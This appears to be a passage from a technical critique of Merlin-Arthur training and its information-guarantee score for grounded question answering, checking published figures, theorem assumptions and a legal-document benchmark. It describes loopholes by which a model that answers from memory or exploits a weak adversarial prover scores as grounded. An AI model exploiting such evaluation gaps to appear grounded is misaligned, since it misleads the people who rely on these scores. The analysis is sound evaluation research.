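This is the original theorem for balanced classes, with $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ set to 1. The score should be set to zero when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.5. Without this cut-off, a model with 50% completeness and 50% soundness would get a perfect score, because $\varepsilon$ would be 1 and the binary entropy of 1 is zero.

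After Merlin-Arthur training, the small Llama model has a conditional EIF of 0.31 on HotpotQA. At a soundness of 90%, the formula gives this value if completeness is about 91%, so the reported score is plausible. The scores in Parcalabescu's article are higher, between 0.55 and 0.6 on five of six dataset settings.

Conditional evaluation also makes models harder to compare, because each model's answers determine which questions it is scored on. A model with 40% accuracy is scored on the 40% of questions that were easiest for it, and training changes which questions those are. A difference in EIF between two models can therefore come from the questions as well as from the models. The selection also favours questions that the model can answer correctly whatever the text contains.

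### Scores that do not follow from the printed rates

Some TriviaQA results in the January version do not match the formula:

| TriviaQA entry | Completeness | Soundness | Printed EIF | EIF from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | 99% | 91% | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Another entry | 99% | 91% | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| An untrained model | 99% | 95% | 0 | 0.68 |

Rounding cannot explain the difference, because any rates that round to 99% and 91% give an EIF between 0.52 and 0.59. Neither version of the paper explains the printed values. The printed rates may be averages over all questions, while the scores use the worse of two groups, as the theorem requires. Or the scores may be averages over many small batches, some of which scored zero.

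The discrepancy affects the paper's conclusion for this dataset. The untrained model has no guaranteed grounding according to the printed scores, but it does better than both other entries according to the formula. It probably reaches 95% soundness on TriviaQA because it knows many of the answers, and the January version counts a correct answer as sound even when Morgana has hidden the evidence.

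### What is the other class?

The theorem needs two classes of inputs, such as boats and islands, so that Morgana can search one class for features that Merlin uses in the other.

Questions paired with their documents don't fall into two such classes. Parcalabescu gets two outcomes by scoring each answer as correct or incorrect, but these labels describe Arthur's answers, not his inputs. Every benchmark question has a correct answer, so if "correct" were a class of inputs, it would contain all of them and the other class would be empty. Morgana would then have no inputs from the other class to search, and the entropy of the class would be 0 bits.

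"Reject" can't be the second class either. In the theorem, Morgana wins if she makes Arthur name the other class, but here Arthur is supposed to say "Reject" when she hides the evidence, so "Reject" has to mean "don't know".

It is better to treat every possible answer as a class. Suppose many buyers ask whether a notice after 15 days is in time, each under a different contract. The precision of the ten-day clause is then the share of contracts with that clause under which the notice is late. Morgana would take a contract that allows 30 days and look in it for sentences that make Arthur answer "late". If she searches perfectly, the min-max theorem applies, because its proof works for any number of classes.

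Under this reading, the guarantee covers everything Arthur sees, including the question. This does little harm for contracts, because the same question has different answers under different contracts. But a trivia question determines the answer by itself: the capital of Australia is Canberra whichever web page the retriever returns, so the question has a precision of 1 even with an empty document.

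An Arthur that has memorized every answer in a trivia benchmark and ignores all documents has 100% completeness and soundness under the January definition, and a conditional EIF of 1. The theorem still holds, since the question and the visible sentences together determine the answer. But none of the information came from the document, whose contribution the EIF is supposed to measure.

When Deiseroth and colleagues hid the entire text from models without Merlin-Arthur training, the probability of the correct answer rose again, which they attribute to the models answering from memory. This no longer happened after the training.

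### Counting only rejection as sound

Parcalabescu's article closes this loophole by counting Arthur as sound only if he rejects Morgana's text. The Arthur with the perfect memory then has a soundness of zero. This stricter rule cannot lower the measured soundness error, so for the same answers it never gives a higher score than the January definition.

This test does not fully establish whether Arthur took his answer from the document or from memory. He could use the text only to decide whether to answer, for example by checking that it contains a sentence about deadlines, and then answer from memory. A more direct test would be to change "ten working days" to "twenty" in the document and check whether his answer changes too.

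Researchers can also leave out questions that a model answers without documents. *ChainCheck* (2026), a protocol for testing whether a system can tell sufficient from insufficient evidence, does this with a reference model. Conditional evaluation does not filter out these questions. *ChainCheck* also warns that near-perfect scores on such tests can hide sensitivity to how researchers built the insufficient cases. The same could happen here if Arthur learned to recognize the gaps Morgana typically leaves but failed to notice when a real retriever had missed a document.

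### Is there one bit to explain?

The conditional EIF assumes that Arthur has exactly one bit of uncertainty about the answer before he sees the document. This holds for yes-or-no questions if both answers are equally common and the question gives no hint of which is correct. The question about the late notice could meet these conditions if half of the contracts allowed more than 15 days.

One bit overstates the uncertainty about an answer that is easy to guess. If the answer to 90% of such questions is "late", an average precision of 0.9 does not guarantee that the selected features are informative, as with the collection that is 90% islands, yet the EIF would be 0.53. Conditional evaluation can make this worse if Arthur tends to get questions with the rarer answer wrong, because it removes those questions.

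The answer to an open question may have more than one bit of uncertainty. If four answers are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. By Fano's inequality, an average precision of 0.8 would then guarantee 0.96 bits of information, compared with 0.28 for two balanced classes. Calculating the guarantee correctly would therefore require an estimate of how uncertain the answer is given the question alone, which neither the paper nor the article provides.

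### The case for κ = 1

Deiseroth and colleagues argue that heavily skewed data are unlikely, because they draw thousands of random samples and the answers come directly from the given text. They expect a high $\kappa$ only in malformed data, such as documents with many conflicting statements, which one could filter out beforehand.

They do not measure $\kappa$, and a large sample does not reduce it, because $\kappa$ is a property of the data distribution. It can be high even when the documents are well formed. Suppose that six short contracts each contain a differently worded ten-day clause, and a seventh quotes all six clauses before replacing them with a 30-day limit. Each clause appears alone in a contract under which the notice is late, and all six appear together in the one contract under which it is on time. This is the same pattern as the fish in the earlier example, so $\kappa$ is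 at least 6.

The provable upper bound on $\kappa$ is too large to be useful for long texts. If 60% of the sentences are hidden, a 40-sentence text has about 63 billion possible selections. A ten-sentence text has only 210, so Morgana could try them all, which would settle $\alpha$. But if $\kappa$ were as high as 210, even a model with perfect completeness would need a soundness error below 0.5% to guarantee that the selected sentences carry any information.

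The score of 0.31 on HotpotQA is sensitive to both constants. It falls to 0.17 if $\kappa/\alpha$ is 2, and to zero if the ratio is a little above 6.

### A weak Morgana makes the score too high

For $\alpha$, Deiseroth and colleagues assume that Morgana is at least as powerful as Merlin, since both use AtMan. Parcalabescu goes further and writes that a weak Morgana makes the score "only pessimistic", because anything it fails to find makes the bound more conservative.

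The theorem implies the opposite of the article's claim, as in the earlier example where a weak Morgana led to a false guarantee. Suppose the best possible Morgana could fool the HotpotQA model on 40% of questions, but the actual Morgana finds only a quarter of these. The measured error is then 10%, and the reported EIF is 0.31. With the true error of 40%, the formula gives 0.03. The article's claim would be correct for a weak Merlin.

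Morgana seems to get weaker as training succeeds. She ranks sentences by how probable a wrong answer becomes without them. Once Arthur reliably gives the correct answer or rejects, this probability is close to zero for every sentence, so the ranking is mostly noise. Deiseroth and colleagues observe that her choices can then "degenerate into uninformed guesses". Before training, she reliably removed the evidence. Afterwards, the share of her texts that still contained the correct answer stayed roughly constant as she hid more, and it could even increase when she hid single tokens instead of sentences.

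A trained Arthur may therefore score well partly because Morgana often leaves the evidence in place. Answering correctly from such a text counts as sound under the January definition but as an error under the stricter one, so a weak Morgana can lower the score under the stricter definition. But the claim does not hold in general. If she removes the evidence but fails to leave the misleading sentence that would have fooled Arthur, he rejects, and the measured soundness is too high under both definitions.

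Parcalabescu also writes that AtMan's choices agree closely with an exhaustive search and refers to the paper for the measurements, but its January version doesn't contain them. Such a comparison would be good evidence about $\alpha$ if it used the trained Arthur and counted how often each search fooled him.

### A hydrogen pipeline and 22 undecidable items

Aleph Alpha also tested its approach on German environmental and administrative law. The documents come from the public approval procedure for a hydrogen pipeline near Lingen. For each of the 100 items, the model must decide whether the facts in the case file fulfil a given legal condition. The possible answers are "fulfilled", "not fulfilled" and "insufficient information". The file contains enough information to decide 78 of the items, but not the other 22.

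The company used an internal model with 30 billion parameters, which it had trained on very different data. This training used reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers on the original text and on Merlin's version, and rejection on Morgana's. For comparison, it trained the same model on the same data without the protocol, and tested four leading commercial models in August 2026. Parcalabescu reports how often each recognized that the file did not settle the matter:

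| Model | Open items recognized, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Internal model, Merlin-Arthur training | 20 |
| Same model, standard training | 11 |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 each |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 |

The difference between the two internal models is the more convincing result. Both answered the same items, and an exact paired test gives a p-value between 0.004 and 0.023, however their mistakes overlap. The 20-to-16 lead over the best commercial models has a p-value of at least 0.125, so chance could explain it. Each model answered each item only once, and all the items concern a single project, so even the clearer result may not carry over to other cases.

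A model that rejected everything would recognize all 22 open items, so results on the other 78 matter too. The Merlin-Arthur model gave 5 wrong verdicts in total and Opus 4.8 gave 15, but Opus 4.8 had the highest overall accuracy. If "wrong verdict" excludes needless rejections, as the article's discussion suggests, the Merlin-Arthur model must have rejected at least ten items that the file settled. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than a missing one.

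One item is about whether the project can get an exemption from nature-protection rules. The developer must apply for the exemption, and it must be necessary because of either an overriding public interest or undue hardship. The file mentions a public interest in hydrogen pipelines, but only to support a different request. The Merlin-Arthur model correctly answered that the information was insufficient. The reason it gave was that the file had no information on whether anyone had applied for or received an exemption. According to Parcalabescu's summary, however, the file does include an application for one, in a landscape-protection area, so part of the model's reason was wrong.

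The company has published all inputs and outputs, so others can check the results. But it was evaluating its own method, and it measured only behaviour. Nobody ran Merlin and Morgana on the case files, so there are no completeness and soundness errors to compute a bound from.

The task would suit the theorem better than the benchmarks do. "Fulfilled" and "not fulfilled" are two real classes, and "insufficient information" corresponds to "don't know". Computing a bound would require many projects for each legal condition, some that fulfil it and some that do not. Morgana would search the files of projects that fail the condition for passages that make Arthur answer "fulfilled". The open items would need separate treatment, because the theorem requires every input to have a class.

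### Grounded answers can be false

Even a valid bound would not show that the documents are correct. Parcalabescu points out that a grounded model treats misinformation in its documents as proof. If the supplier extended the deadline to 20 days in a later amendment that the retriever missed, "the notice is late" follows from the original contract but is false. A model can also give a true answer that the document does not support, if it learned the fact in training.

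The paper's *groundedness* measure is even weaker. It records whether the correct answer appears in the text that remains visible. For TriviaQA, Deiseroth and colleagues search the text for the answer string, so a page that mentions Canberra only as a concert venue would count as evidence that Canberra is Australia's capital. The measure also doesn't show whether Arthur used the passage.

The EIF is an average over a test set. A score of 0.31 corresponds to an average precision of about 0.82, which by Markov's inequality allows up to 37% of answers to rest on text with a precision of 0.5 or less. Parcalabescu suggests that a number like the EIF can support a single answer when someone has to justify a decision to an auditor or a court, but the score does not show whether that particular answer rests on such text.
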